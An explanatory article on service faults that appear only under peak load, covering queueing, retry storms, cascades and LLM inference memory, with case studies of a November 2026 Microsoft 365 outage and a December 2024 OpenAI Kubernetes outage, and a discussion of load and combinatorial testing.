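# Testing AI systems for failures that only matter under peak load

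## Why a fault can be harmless at low load and serious at peak

An AI service such as a chatbot runs on many shared computers, and demand on them rises and falls through the day. Some faults do no visible harm when demand is low but cause serious failures when demand is high, or when a breakdown leaves fewer computers to do the same work. The fault can be in the AI model, the ordinary software around it, or the electricity supply. These faults are hard to catch beforehand because engineers often test changes at a quiet time or on a small copy of the service, and the fault may have no observable effect in those tests. Much of the explanation is arithmetic and applies to any system that answers requests, with or without AI.

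### Waiting time and spare capacity

Load is the work arriving at a system per unit of time, for example the number of requests per second. Capacity is the most work the system can complete per unit of time. Utilisation is load divided by capacity, so a server that can answer 100 requests a second and receives 50 has a utilisation of 50 percent. Requests also differ in how much work they need, which *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), a study of outages at internet companies, takes into account. A system that can do 100 units of work a second can answer 100 requests a second if each needs one unit, or 50 if each needs two. Its capacity in requests per second can therefore halve without any machine breaking, because each request now needs twice as much work.

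One might expect trouble to begin only when load exceeds capacity. It begins earlier, because requests do not arrive at even intervals. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a formula for the simplest case, which course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare derive. There is one server, requests arrive at random, and the time each one needs varies at random around an average. As long as load stays below capacity,

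average time in system = 1 / (capacity − load)

where the time in the system covers both the waiting and the work itself. Capacity minus load is the spare capacity, so the average time is one divided by whatever capacity is left over.

If a server can answer 100 requests a second, each request takes an average of 10 milliseconds of work. At a load of 50 requests a second, an average request spends 20 milliseconds in the system. At 90 it spends 100 milliseconds, and at 99 it spends a full second, nearly all of it waiting. Load nearly doubles from the first case to the last, but the time increases fiftyfold. Mitzenmacher and Shahout (2025), in *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs*, give the same results in units of the average job: 2 job-lengths at 50 percent utilisation, 10 at 90 percent and 100 at 99 percent.

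Requests come in clumps, and a server near its limit takes much longer to clear them. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second, and ten extra requests arrive at almost the same moment. At a load of 50 requests a second, it has room for 50 more and clears the extra ten in about a fifth of a second. At a load of 99, it has room for only one more a second, so the same ten take about ten seconds to clear, and more clumps will have arrived by then.

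Now remove a tenth of the capacity, so that the server can answer only 90 requests a second.

| Load (requests per second) | Average time at capacity 100 | Average time at capacity 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 milliseconds | 25 milliseconds |
| 80 | 50 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds |
| 90 | 100 milliseconds | none: the queue grows without limit |
| 99 | 1 second | none: the queue grows without limit |

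At a load of 50 requests per second, the loss adds five milliseconds to each request, and nobody notices. At 90 the server has no spare capacity, so it can't reliably catch up after a burst, and the queue grows without limit. At 95 the growth becomes steady, because only 90 requests leave each second. After ten minutes 3,000 requests are waiting, and a new request waits more than half a minute.

The missing tenth might come from a software update with one inefficient step in it. That inefficiency is a latent defect: a fault that is present but has no visible effect until certain conditions occur. The trigger is the event that starts the failure, in this case a busy morning that brings the load up to 90. The update may have gone in weeks before, and an engineer who looks only at what changed that morning will find nothing except more customers. In the 21 public incident reports that Huang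 and colleagues collected, 45 percent of the incidents had more than one trigger. (They count a latent bug as a trigger in its own right. It is clearer to keep the word for the event that brings the bug out.)

The formula ignores the fact that real services have many servers, which keeps waits short until utilisation is closer to 100 percent, and that real users eventually give up waiting. But the general shape of the curve is the same. Waits stay nearly flat over a wide range of load, where losing some capacity hardly matters, and then rise steeply, where the same loss makes them much longer. A test at low load can therefore measure the loss of capacity accurately without showing what that loss will do at peak.

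### Overload that spreads

The damage often spreads beyond one server, because services divide their work among many machines and pass it to the others when one fails. In a cascade, each part that fails adds strain to the parts still working. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running reliable services, gives an example with two clusters, or groups of servers. Cluster A is handling 1,000 requests a second when cluster B fails. B's traffic moves to A, which now receives 1,200 requests a second, more than it can handle. A's servers run short of memory or processing time, and some of them crash. The number of requests that A answers successfully then drops well below 1,000 a second. If there are other clusters, the software that distributes traffic sends them the overflow, and they can fail in the same way within a couple of minutes.

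Moving traffic away from a broken cluster is a safety measure that works when load is low. If cluster A had been handling 500 requests a second, it could have taken on another 200 without harm. The spare capacity of the surviving machines at that moment determines whether failover keeps the service running or brings down the rest of it.

A cascade can also continue after the load drops below the level that started it. Google describes a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second and begins to crash at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 will almost certainly not help, because most of the servers are by then down or restarting. If a tenth of them are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000 before the rest can recover. Under a heavier load, each server that restarts is overloaded and crashes again.

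### Overload that outlasts its trigger

In Google's example, as in many large outages, the failure continues after the original disturbance is over. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern and gave a common description of it in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. A metastable failure is an overload that continues after its trigger has gone because the system's own reactions sustain it. The system starts in a vulnerable state, in which it copes with its load as long as nothing disturbs it. A trigger then overloads it for a time. The overload creates more work or destroys capacity, and this feedback, called a sustaining effect, keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has passed. When the load is low enough, the system is in a stable state instead and recovers from a temporary overload by itself.

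The most common sustaining effect is the retry, which sustained more than half of the incidents in the survey by Huang and colleagues. When a request fails or takes too long, the program that sent it (the client) usually sends it again. An overload fed by these resent requests is called a retry storm. The slides for Huang and colleagues' conference talk contain an example that readers can work through by hand.

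Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Background activity then interferes with its machines and reduces capacity to 600, so each second 100 more requests arrive than the service can complete. After ten seconds, 1,000 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about 1.7 seconds. The delay keeps growing until it passes the clients' time limit. The clients then count their requests as failed and send them again. If every request is sent twice, the load doubles to 1,400 requests a second.

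When the interference stops, capacity returns to 1,000. That would be enough for the original load of 700, but the load is now 1,400, so requests still time out and clients still resend them. The overload can continue until someone intervenes, for instance by blocking part of the traffic or switching off the retries.

During a retry storm, the servers are fully busy and may even be completing 1,000 requests a second, but many of the answers go to clients that have stopped waiting for them. Engineers distinguish throughput, the work a system completes, from goodput, the part of that work that is useful. In a retry storm, throughput can be high while goodput is close to zero. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, calls this state "up, but down" in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*. A monitor that checks only whether the servers are running and busy will not detect the problem.

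If retries can at most double the load, a service with a capacity of 1,000 is safe from a lasting storm as long as its ordinary load is under 500. Above that, it is in the vulnerable state. At 450, a severe interruption might double the load to 900, which is still below 1,000, so the backlog drains when capacity returns. At 700, the load could double to 1,400, which is more than the service can handle even at full capacity. Yet on an ordinary day the two situations look the same, because the service answers every request promptly at either load. In practice the threshold is less sharp. Huang and colleagues found that the closer a system runs to its capacity, the smaller and shorter the trigger needed to set off a lasting storm.

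Operators run services in a vulnerable state because it is much cheaper. Unused capacity costs money every day, and the event that triggers a failure may not come for years. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, a store of recent answers, which handles nine in ten requests, so the service can now handle 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database. The cache refills only as the database returns answers, and at ten times its capacity the database returns very few in time.

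Retries are similarly attractive. Most failures on a quiet day are brief and isolated, so a second attempt succeeds and lowers the daily error rate. Brooker points out that a team watching this rate will conclude that more retries improve the service, even though each added retry also makes a retry storm more likely. This is an unusual latent defect because the retry code does exactly what its designers intended. Bronson and colleagues treat the feedback loop, rather than the trigger, as the root cause, because many triggers can start the same loop and an engineer who repairs only the latest trigger leaves the loop in place. Brooker agrees but thinks they overstate how new the idea is, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research have long known about such behaviour.

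Bronson and colleagues also wrote in 2021 that metastable failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, have since proposed predicting them with queueing models and simulation, and researchers have now measured them on AI servers. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, found that after a 107-second surge, a language-model server with retries enabled delivered none of the calls that followed. Cache problems can also cause these failures. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, found that a ten-minute surge cut the useful output of a server for AI agents by about 88 percent over the next hour, at a load it had handled before, because its cache no longer held what returning requests needed.

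### Why the load on a language model is hard to predict

Requests to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, vary widely, although the worked examples treat them as much alike. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor must read the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that define it, from memory. Reading them for one request takes almost as long as reading them for many, so the server groups requests into a batch and computes the next token for all of them together. The number of requests in the batch is called the batch size. As Mitzenmacher and Shahout explain, current servers revise the batch after every token, so when one request's answer is complete, another from the queue can take its place. Each request in the batch also uses memory for its intermediate results, and this use grows with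 every token until the answer ends. When the memory is full, new requests have to wait in the queue.

A long answer therefore takes up more memory and holds it for longer. Nie, Si and Zhou (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference*, add up the memory a request occupies at every step. By this measure, a 512-token prompt uses about 25 times as much memory with a 2,000-token answer as with a 200-token answer, although the answer is only ten times as long. A server's capacity then depends on what people ask it. In their tests, one processor running a small model completed about 3.4 requests a second when prompts and answers were each at most 1,600 tokens long, but only 0.6 a second on a set of questions about very long documents. On the first kind of traffic, the queue stayed at about five requests or fewer when one or three requests arrived each second,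 but at five a second it grew steadily for as long as the test ran. This is the same pattern as in the simple formula, except that the limit changes with the traffic, so a service can become overloaded while the number of requests per second stays the same.

The operator also cannot tell from a prompt how long the answer will be. The model picks each token partly at random, and the answer ends when it happens to pick a special end marker. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) ran each of 1,000 real prompts 100 times. On average, a prompt's 99th-percentile answer length was about 11 times its median. This uncertainty matters because a server that knows the size of each job can reduce delays by serving the shortest first. In the calculations that Mitzenmacher and Shahout reproduce, always working on the job with the least time remaining reduces the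 average time to complete a job at 99 percent utilisation from 100 job-lengths to about 18. With rough predictions, the figure is about 29. At 50 percent utilisation all three figures lie between 1.4 and 2, so poor predictions add much more delay at peak than in quiet periods.

### Three ways load matters

Load can expose a defect, widen its effects, or change the system's output. One incident may involve more than one of these, but they are worth distinguishing because they call for different tests.

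The inefficient update that takes away a tenth of the capacity and the retry rule are both examples of exposure. Below some threshold, the defect has no effect that users could notice, so ordinary tests at quiet times, which check whether each answer is right and prompt, won't reveal it, however many are run. The tester has to cross the threshold by raising the load or reducing capacity. Google's handbook calls load testing to the point of failure the most important exercise for preventing server overload, because it is very hard to predict which resource will run out and what will happen when it does.

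A defect can also do harm at any load, with traffic determining how many people it affects. Suppose one server in a hundred returns wrong answers and requests are spread equally across all servers. About ten people get a wrong answer in an hour with 1,000 requests, and about 10,000 do in an hour with a million. A test at a quiet time can find this defect if it sends enough requests, though 100 requests would still miss it about 37 percent of the time. An estimate of the harm based on such a test may be badly wrong, especially if the faulty server's share of traffic also changes during busy periods.

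Changes in output are the easiest to overlook because every request may still succeed. Some changes are deliberate. Google advises services under heavy load to return results that take less computation, so a search engine might search only part of its data. Response times stay acceptable and the error count stays at zero, but the answers get worse. Google also warns that code which rarely runs often does not work, and suggests keeping a few servers close to overload so that this code runs regularly. Other changes are unintended. On a language-model server, for example, the batch size can affect the arithmetic and therefore the answer. To detect either kind of change, a tester has to check the content of the answers while the system is busy. This is part of load-aware evaluation, which measures correctness and safety at the load the system will meet in use as well as when it is idle.

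## Microsoft 365, November 2026: a defect that needed three conditions at once

On 12 November 2026, most people who tried to open their mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, could not, and for many the problem lasted most of a day. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, traces the outage to a latent defect in Windows code on the servers that carry Exchange Online's traffic. The defect took effect when three conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams (Microsoft's chat and meeting service) had moved onto the same servers, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft issues these reports to customers through its admin centre, but this account relies on a copy posted on GitHub, outside Microsoft's own sites.

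Microsoft lists fourteen affected services, including its AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, as well as Teams, the file services SharePoint and OneDrive, and the security product Defender. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), a plain-language account, these services had problems mostly in the parts that rely on Exchange Online. Copilot failed because it depended on the broken servers. The defect was not in an AI model, so a test of Copilot's language model would have found nothing wrong.

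### Why the load tests missed it

Connections to Exchange Online and many other Microsoft services pass through gateway servers that route them. In July, Microsoft began installing a Windows fix made specially for these servers. The fix had passed load testing, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without visible trouble. But it contained a defect that caused lock contention, which used up a server's processor time and memory under heavy load.

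A lock is a mechanism that lets only one task at a time use a piece of shared data, and contention means that many tasks are waiting for the same lock. Testing a small machine at its limit can miss contention that would appear on a larger one, as some invented figures show. Suppose each request needs 10 milliseconds of processor time and must hold a certain lock for one of them. The lock can then serve at most 1,000 requests a second, however many cores (separate computing units) the processor has. A machine with four cores runs out of processor time at 400 requests a second, when the lock is in use only 40 percent of the time. A machine with 32 cores has enough processor time for 3,200, but the lock limits it to 1,000. Past that point requests pile up in memory, and in many designs the waiting tasks also use processor time by repeatedly checking the lock.

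"Our load testing tended to focus on weaker hardware with fewer cores," Microsoft wrote in a preliminary report on 15 November, but the contention was worse on newer machines with more cores. The Register quoted the report in an extract carried by Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). Office Watch notes that the test traffic also differed from real traffic. The defect was specific to a configuration that Exchange Online used and was absent from the standard Windows deployment, so other Windows users could not have run into it first.

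### How the three conditions combined

The first two conditions were in place long before the outage. Nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity had been out of service since the day before. Microsoft's preliminary report attributed this to an unrelated issue, and its final report to planned maintenance. Then, at 01:07 UTC on 12 November, Teams traffic moved from another gateway system to the one that Exchange Online uses, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (2026). The move was automatic and fairly routine. It was evening on the US East Coast, and the gateway handled the load for the next 15 hours. Microsoft dates the start of the outage to 16:20 UTC, or 11:20 a.m. in New York.

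Microsoft has not published the traffic on each server, but an example with invented figures shows how a system can keep working under any two of the conditions and fail under all three. Suppose there are 100 gateway servers. Each can handle 1,000 requests a second without the defect, but locks up above 700 with it.

| Conditions present | Requests per second | Servers in service | Requests per server |
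|---|---|---|---|
| Peak traffic only | 50,000 | 100 | 500 |
| Peak traffic and maintenance | 50,000 | 86 | 581 |
| Peak traffic and Teams | 62,000 | 100 | 620 |
| Maintenance and Teams, off-peak | 40,000 | 86 | 465 |
| All three | 62,000 | 86 | 721 |

Only the last row crosses 700. Without the defect, 721 requests a second would be an unremarkable 72 percent utilisation.

Microsoft stated that the three conditions together are "within normal operating parameters" and would not have caused a disruption without the defect. In the preliminary report, the company similarly wrote that the service had "sufficient capacity headroom" while the 14 percent was missing. Both statements may well be true of the gateway as its engineers designed it, but the July update had lowered the load that each server could bear. An estimate of spare capacity holds only for the software on which it was measured,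 and this one evidently did not take the update into account. In the example, an operator who believes that the servers are at 72 percent of capacity is running them at 103 percent.

### How the failure spread

When a gateway server stopped responding, the traffic software sent that server's connections to the next healthy one. But the other servers had the same defect and were already close to triggering it, so the extra traffic triggered it on them too.

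In the invented example, all 86 servers are slightly above the limit, and the ones that happen to receive a burst lock up first. After ten lock up, the remaining 76 each receive 816 requests a second. After thirty lock up, each remaining server receives 1,107, which would overload even a server without the defect. With only 20 left, each would receive 3,100. The defect is needed to start the cascade, but the redistributed traffic would eventually be enough to continue it.

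Within two hours, more than 80 percent of Microsoft's gateway servers were unresponsive. The company divides its gateway by region to contain failures, but this one spread between regions anyway, and the preliminary report did not explain why. Microsoft also runs a second, separate gateway system. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive could move their traffic to it, but Exchange Online could not do so on the same scale. EconoTimes reports that most of the other affected services stayed largely accessible, while email did not.

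The outage affected users widely but unevenly. Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about outages, logged reports from 74 countries and territories within about an hour, and authorities in Japan, Singapore and Australia said the outage affected some of their operations. Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, writes that many customers could not reach Copilot, Exchange or Defender. Microsoft's preliminary report gave no count of the people affected.

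### Recovery and repairs

At first, restarted servers failed again as soon as they came back, because waiting traffic overwhelmed them. Microsoft's automated recovery was not built to handle most of the gateway being down. Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge of Copilot, said that the normal tools "were unable to quickly revert the change", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. This was because the change was months old. Engineers instead had to write a new update that returned the Windows code to its earlier working state.

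They began to install it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage started. By then it was the middle of the night in North America, so one of the three conditions had been gone for hours, but the servers were still failing. That resembles a metastable failure, in which an overload continues after its trigger is gone. The resemblance may be only partial, because the defect was still on the servers and kept their capacity low. It isn't clear whether the waiting traffic alone could have kept servers without the defect overloaded.

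The engineers brought servers back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe. Webmail was working normally worldwide by 14:17 UTC, and Microsoft dates the end of the impact to 16:10, 23 hours and 50 minutes after the outage began. Many users had service back sooner. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) reports that email began arriving again after nearly 18 hours. Microsoft had allowed extra time to deliver incoming messages so that they would not bounce. It then continued monitoring the servers and clearing the backlog, and declared the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on 14 November, almost 36 hours after it began.

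Hale (2026) reports in *Microsoft declared an internal 'Code Red' after historic M365 outage* that Microsoft later declared an internal "Code Red" over the outage. The repairs will take much longer than the recovery did. According to *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the final report by the consultancy 365Fanatic, the promised next steps run into 2027 and some have no date yet.

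### What test would have found the defect

The most direct way to find the defect would have been to load the newer, many-core machines until they failed, using Exchange Online's configuration and realistic traffic. The engineers would not have needed to imitate the maintenance or the Teams move. In the invented example, all three conditions raise the number of requests that each server receives, so any test that went above 700 would have exposed the fault.

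Engineers can do this with fairly little effort by sending one live server a growing share of the real traffic and watching how it behaves. Thehardware, configuration and mix of requests are then automatically right, and if the server locks up, they lose only one of many. They would have to repeat the test after every update to the gateway, since any update can change the limit.

This answer assumes that only the amount of load mattered, and the phrase "increased load" in Microsoft's summary supports that reading. But the Teams move also changed the mix of traffic. If Teams connections used the contested lock more heavily than email connections did, a test with only email traffic could have reached the same number of requests and passed. The tester would then have needed the right combination of conditions, which is a harder problem.

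Waiting for the combination to turn up in ordinary use is a poor substitute for a test. Suppose that maintenance is under way in 10 percent of hours, Teams traffic is on the shared gateway in 5 percent, and traffic is at its peak in 10 percent. If the three are independent, the share of hours in which all of them hold is

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0005

or one hour in 2,000. A year has 8,760 hours, so the total is about 4.4 hours a year. If these come in stretches of two hours, there are about two stretches a year, and the chance of meeting none in three and a half months is slightly better than even. The update's clean record from July to November was therefore weak evidence that it was sound.

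Real conditions are rarely independent, and schedules can raise or lower the figure. A rule against maintenance at peak times would bring it to zero. But if engineers often moved Teams traffic because they were working on some of the servers, half of the hours with moved traffic might fall during maintenance, instead of the tenth expected if the two were independent. The figure would then rise to about 22 hours a year. Duration also matters, because traffic peaks every working day, so maintenance and a traffic move that overlap for a full working day will coincide with a peak. In November, the two only had to overlap until late morning in New York to coincide with the peak.

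### Combinatorial testing

When engineers don't know which conditions matter, they can list the plausible ones and test them in combination. Ten on/off conditions have 1,024 combinations, usually too many to run a full load test on each. But there are only 45 pairs and 120 triples of conditions, and engineers can use combinatorial testing to choose a short series of tests that covers all of these small groups. The method relies on the assumption that most faults need only a few conditions to coincide, whatever the others are.

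The saving comes from setting all ten conditions on or off in every test, so that each test covers one setting of each of the 45 pairs. A pair such as maintenance and peak traffic has four settings to test: both on, both off, and each one on without the other. Six tests cover all four settings for every pair. In the first test, every condition is off. In the other five, each condition is on in exactly three tests, and no two conditions have the same three. There are exactly ten ways to choose three tests out of five, one for each condition. Any two of these choices share at least one test, because there are only five tests, so every pair is on together at least once. Since the choices differ, each condition is also on in some test where the other is off.

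These six tests would not reliably find a defect that needs three conditions, because they never switch on 30 of the 120 possible triples together. Covering all eight on/off settings of every triple takes twelve tests, which is still far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations.

Even the twelve tests might have missed Microsoft's defect, which arguably needed more than three conditions, because the number of cores and the Exchange Online configuration also mattered. If both count as conditions, the defect needed five at once. Five on/off conditions have 32 possible combinations, so a series that covers every combination for each group of five needs at least 32 tests. Each would be a large load test, because the gateway serves much of the world's office email, and the whole series would have to be repeated for every update that might matter.

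Treating conditions as on or off also ignores how strong each one is. In the invented example, a tester who sets the combined peak at 58,000 requests a second instead of 62,000 puts only 674 on each server, and the test passes even though all three conditions are on. This is a reason to combine the two methods and raise the load well past the expected peak in each combination of conditions. A list of on-or-off conditions also leaves out their order and duration, which can matter if a fault appears only after memory has been filling for hours.

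The series can also cover only the conditions that someone thought to list. Microsoft tested the July update under load. The update could have passed all twelve tests, with maintenance, moved traffic and peak demand in every combination, if engineers had run them on the machines with fewer cores.

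## OpenAI, December 2024: a change that passed its test on a small cluster

Microsoft tested its update on machines too small to show the fault. OpenAI had made a similar mistake two years earlier with a whole cluster that was too small. On 10 December 2024, its engineers installed a new monitoring service on a staging cluster, a group of computers used to test changes before they go live, and it worked as expected. The next afternoon they installed it on the live clusters. Within an hour, ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and the API (through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models) were all failing. The last cluster recovered more than four hours later, according to the company's account of the outage, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024).

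The damaging load came from OpenAI's own machines and depended on the number of machines in each cluster. Customer demand had little to do with it, so testing the staging cluster at its maximum traffic would probably not have exposed the fault either.

### Nodes, the control plane and name lookup

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters managed by Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many computers. Each computer in a cluster is a node. Most nodes form the data plane, which does the work that users want, such as running a language model. A few machines form the control plane, which records what should run where and carries out changes. Engineers and programs send requests to the control plane's API servers.

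A cluster can run for a while without its control plane. *Breaking down OpenAI's outage* (Mauskop, 2024) explains that nobody can install new software and the cluster stops replacing broken machines, but programs that are already running should carry on. At OpenAI, many running programs failed because they could no longer find each other. Programs in a cluster contact one another by name, and a DNS server translates each name into a network address. The addresses change as Kubernetes moves programs between nodes, so the DNS servers depend on the control plane for current addresses.

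OpenAI wrote that every such lookup requires the API server. Mauskop, an engineer at the hosting company Render, thinks this isn't quite right. A DNS server needs the API server only when it starts, and can then answer from memory. But a common Kubernetes setup tool puts the DNS servers on the control plane's machines, where an overload, or an attempt to relieve one, can force them to restart. That happened at Render in January 2022, and the company then moved its DNS servers elsewhere. When a monitoring service overwhelmed several of Render's control planes in May 2024, the programs on its data plane kept running. Mauskop suspects but could not confirm that OpenAI's DNS servers were also on the control plane's machines. If they were, a few lines of configuration would have made the outage much milder.

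### Why the small cluster showed nothing

The new service made every node run operations on the API servers, and each operation took more computing resources the larger the cluster was. OpenAI did not name the operation, but Mauskop describes a likely candidate. A monitoring service usually runs one copy on each node, and each copy may request a list of the programs running on its own node. The control plane's database does not index programs by node, so the API server may have to read the list for the whole cluster and discard nearly all of it.

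A larger cluster then sends more requests, and each request costs more. If each of n nodes makes a request whose cost is proportional to n,

total cost ∝ n × n = n²

A 50-node cluster is a hundredth the size of a 5,000-node cluster, but the monitoring service puts only one ten-thousandth as much load on its control plane. Suppose each node runs ten programs, each copy of the monitoring service sends one request a minute, and the control plane can read 100 million records a minute.

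| Nodes | Records read per request | Records read per minute | Share of control plane's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 25,000 | 0.025 percent |
| 500 | 5,000 | 2.5 million | 2.5 percent |
| 3,000 | 30,000 | 90 million | 90 percent |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 250 million | 250 percent |

Nobody would notice an extra 0.025 percent. Operators often give large clusters more API servers, but even if capacity grew in proportion to the number of nodes, utilisation would still be a hundred times higher on the largest cluster than on the smallest.

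Before the rollout, OpenAI's engineers checked processor and memory use in every cluster to make sure the new service would not crowd out the programs already there, but they did not check the load on the API servers.

The company had seen this kind of fault before. OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 2,500 nodes* (2018) describes two monitoring programs that queried the API servers from every node and caused trouble only once a cluster had passed about 1,000 nodes. OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) reports that the team running its research clusters by then tried to keep programs that run on every node from contacting the API servers. OpenAI's *Elevated Error Rate for ChatGPT and API* (2024) reports that on 25 November 2024, sixteen days before the outage, a change to some labels caused no trouble on the small clusters but then overwhelmed the control planes of three of the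 largest.

### How cached lookups hid the damage

OpenAI published this timeline for 11 December, in Pacific time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:23 p.m. | Engineers merge the change, which starts the automatic rollout |
| 2:51 to 3:20 p.m. | The rollout reaches all clusters |
| 3:13 p.m. | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 p.m. | Customers begin to see minor effects, and engineers identify the cause |
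| 3:27 p.m. | Engineers begin moving traffic away from the affected clusters |
| 3:40 p.m. | The effect on customers reaches its maximum |
| 4:36 p.m. | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 p.m. | The last cluster recovers |

The alerts came 22 minutes after the rollout reached its first cluster and seven minutes before it finished. Much of the delay came from each node's cache of recent DNS lookups. When a control plane failed, programs kept using the cached addresses. Services began to fail as those addresses expired over the next 20 minutes.

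Such a delay can let a fault spread during a rollout. Suppose a company has ten groups of clusters and changes one group every three minutes. If the first symptoms appear 20 minutes after the first change, seven groups already have the fault.

Once the caches were empty, lookups that the nodes had been answering themselves went to the DNS servers, which put still more load on the control plane.

A week earlier, an upgrade had cut off OpenAI's identity system from a DNS cache, and user requests stalled for 30 seconds. OpenAI's *API & ChatGPT Performance Degradation* (2024) says the company was improving a "chaos test system", which causes failures on purpose, to find such dependencies in a controlled way, but by 11 December it had not found the one involved in that day's outage.

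### Locked out of the repair

The engineers knew the cause at 3:16, but the first cluster took another 80 minutes to recover. To remove the monitoring service, they had to send a command to the control plane, and the API servers were too overloaded to accept it.

The engineers tried three remedies at once: shrinking the clusters, blocking network access to the API servers to stop new resource-intensive requests, and adding more API servers. If the load did grow as n squared, shrinking a cluster would have been especially effective. In the invented example, going from 5,000 nodes to 3,000 removes 40 percent of the nodes but reduces the load from 250 percent of capacity to 90 percent. Together, these measures gave the engineers enough access to remove the service.

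Some clusters then had a second surge, when many services tried to download resources at the same moment and hit the download limits. Engineers had to intervene by hand. On an ordinary day, services restart at different times, so the limits don't matter. Suppose a download takes one minute and the storage system can serve 50 downloads at a time at full speed. If 5,000 services start together, the last one takes at least 100 minutes to get its download.

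OpenAI had also seen a smaller version of this problem. In 2021 it wrote that adding hundreds of nodes at once could overload the API servers, and that spreading out the additions by even a few seconds had helped avoid outages. A related failure on 4 March 2026 shows that a surge can happen without downloads. A safety mechanism had paused changes to how OpenAI's computers were shared among its models. When the pause ended, the queued changes ran together and took several model servers out of service at the same time, according to OpenAI (2026).

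### Testing without a full-size copy

A test cluster as large as the largest live one would have exposed the fault, but it would cost about as much. Engineers can use cheaper methods to look for resource use that grows with cluster size.

One method is to measure the load at several small sizes and extrapolate. In the example, clusters of 50, 100 and 200 nodes read 25,000, 100,000 and 400,000 records a minute. Each doubling of the cluster quadruples the load, so a cluster of 5,000 nodes, 25 times as large as the last one measured, should read 25², or 625, times as many records. That gives 250 million a minute, which is the correct figure. The tester has to count records or requests directly, because at these sizes the extra processor use is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

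Extrapolation can go badly wrong if the load has more than one part. Suppose each node also causes a fixed 5,000 records to be read per minute. The totals at the three sizes become 275,000, 600,000 and 1.4 million, so the load slightly more than doubles each time and looks nearly proportional to size. A tester who scales up the 200-node total in proportion predicts 35 million at 5,000 nodes. The true figure is 275 million, because the squared part, which was the smaller part at 200 nodes, now makes up most of the load.

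Other faults have no visible effect at small sizes. In *Understanding and Detecting Scalability Faults in Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, Zhu, Ayinmode and colleagues (2026) studied 444 faults that appear only when something about a system grows large, 98 of them tied to the size of the cluster. In one, the software identified each worker process by a 16-bit number, which limited a deployment to about 32,000 workers, so measurements at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 workers would all have looked normal.

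Zhu and colleagues also built a tool that automates the measuring on a single machine. The tester writes a script that gradually increases some quantity, such as the number of nodes or tables, while the tool counts how often each loop in the program runs. The tool then picks out loops whose counts rise with that quantity and checks whether they do something risky, such as holding a lock. It found the code behind 38 of 55 known faults. The 17 it missed all involved several tasks running at once. It also cannot find a fault tied to a quantity that the script never increases.

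A company can also test a change on its live clusters by rolling it out in stages and waiting longer than the cache lifetime between stages. If the company with ten groups waits 30 minutes after each one, only the first group has the fault when symptoms appear, though the whole rollout takes four and a half hours instead of 27 minutes. At least one of the largest clusters also has to come early. The label change of 25 November went first to small clusters, where it was harmless, and waiting longer on those would have revealed nothing.

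The engineer Lorin Hochstein points out in *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) that each stage of a gradual rollout produces fewer errors, which makes them harder to spot and to connect with the change. Hochstein also argues that trying a change on a small share of live traffic cannot prevent problems that occur only under full load. That is true if engineers only watch for failures, but they can also measure the load on the API servers. If they installed the monitoring service on a tenth of the nodes in the 5,000-node cluster, nothing would fail, but they could see that the service was using 25 percent of the control plane's capacity and that the full rollout would need 250 percent.

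The remaining option is to simulate the nodes but keep a real control plane. *Melding the Serverless Control Plane with the Conventional Cluster Manager* (2025) used this method to avoid the prohibitive cost of a large physical cluster, and *KUBEDIRECT* (2026) used simulated node software to test clusters of 500 to 4,000 nodes. *ARBITER* (2026) simulated up to 5,000 nodes, and the control plane assigned 25,000 groups of programs to them. The simulation did not start those programs or carry traffic between them. A monitoring service installed on such a cluster would therefore send no requests, and the test would pass. The tester would have to record the requests from one real node and use a load generator, a program that sends artificial requests, to send them on behalf of all 5,000. That could reveal the overloaded control plane, but not the DNS failure, because no services would be running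 that could lose contact with each other.

Better software can also reduce the work each request takes. Google Cloud describes changes that let Kubernetes API servers answer list requests from memory instead of querying the database each time. The number of requests still grows with the cluster, so these changes raise the cluster size at which trouble starts but don't remove the need to test for it.

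### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

OpenAI listed five changes after the outage:

1. It would roll out all infrastructure configuration changes in phases, and monitor the control plane as well as the services.
2. It would run fault-injection tests, in which engineers cause a failure on purpose. Some would check that the data plane can run without the control plane for longer, and others would release bad changes deliberately to see whether its systems detect and reverse them.
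3. It would build an emergency way for engineers to reach the API servers in any circumstances.
4. It would make running services independent of the control plane, including for DNS.
5. It would speed up recovery with better caching and limits on start-up downloads, and would practise replacing an entire cluster quickly.

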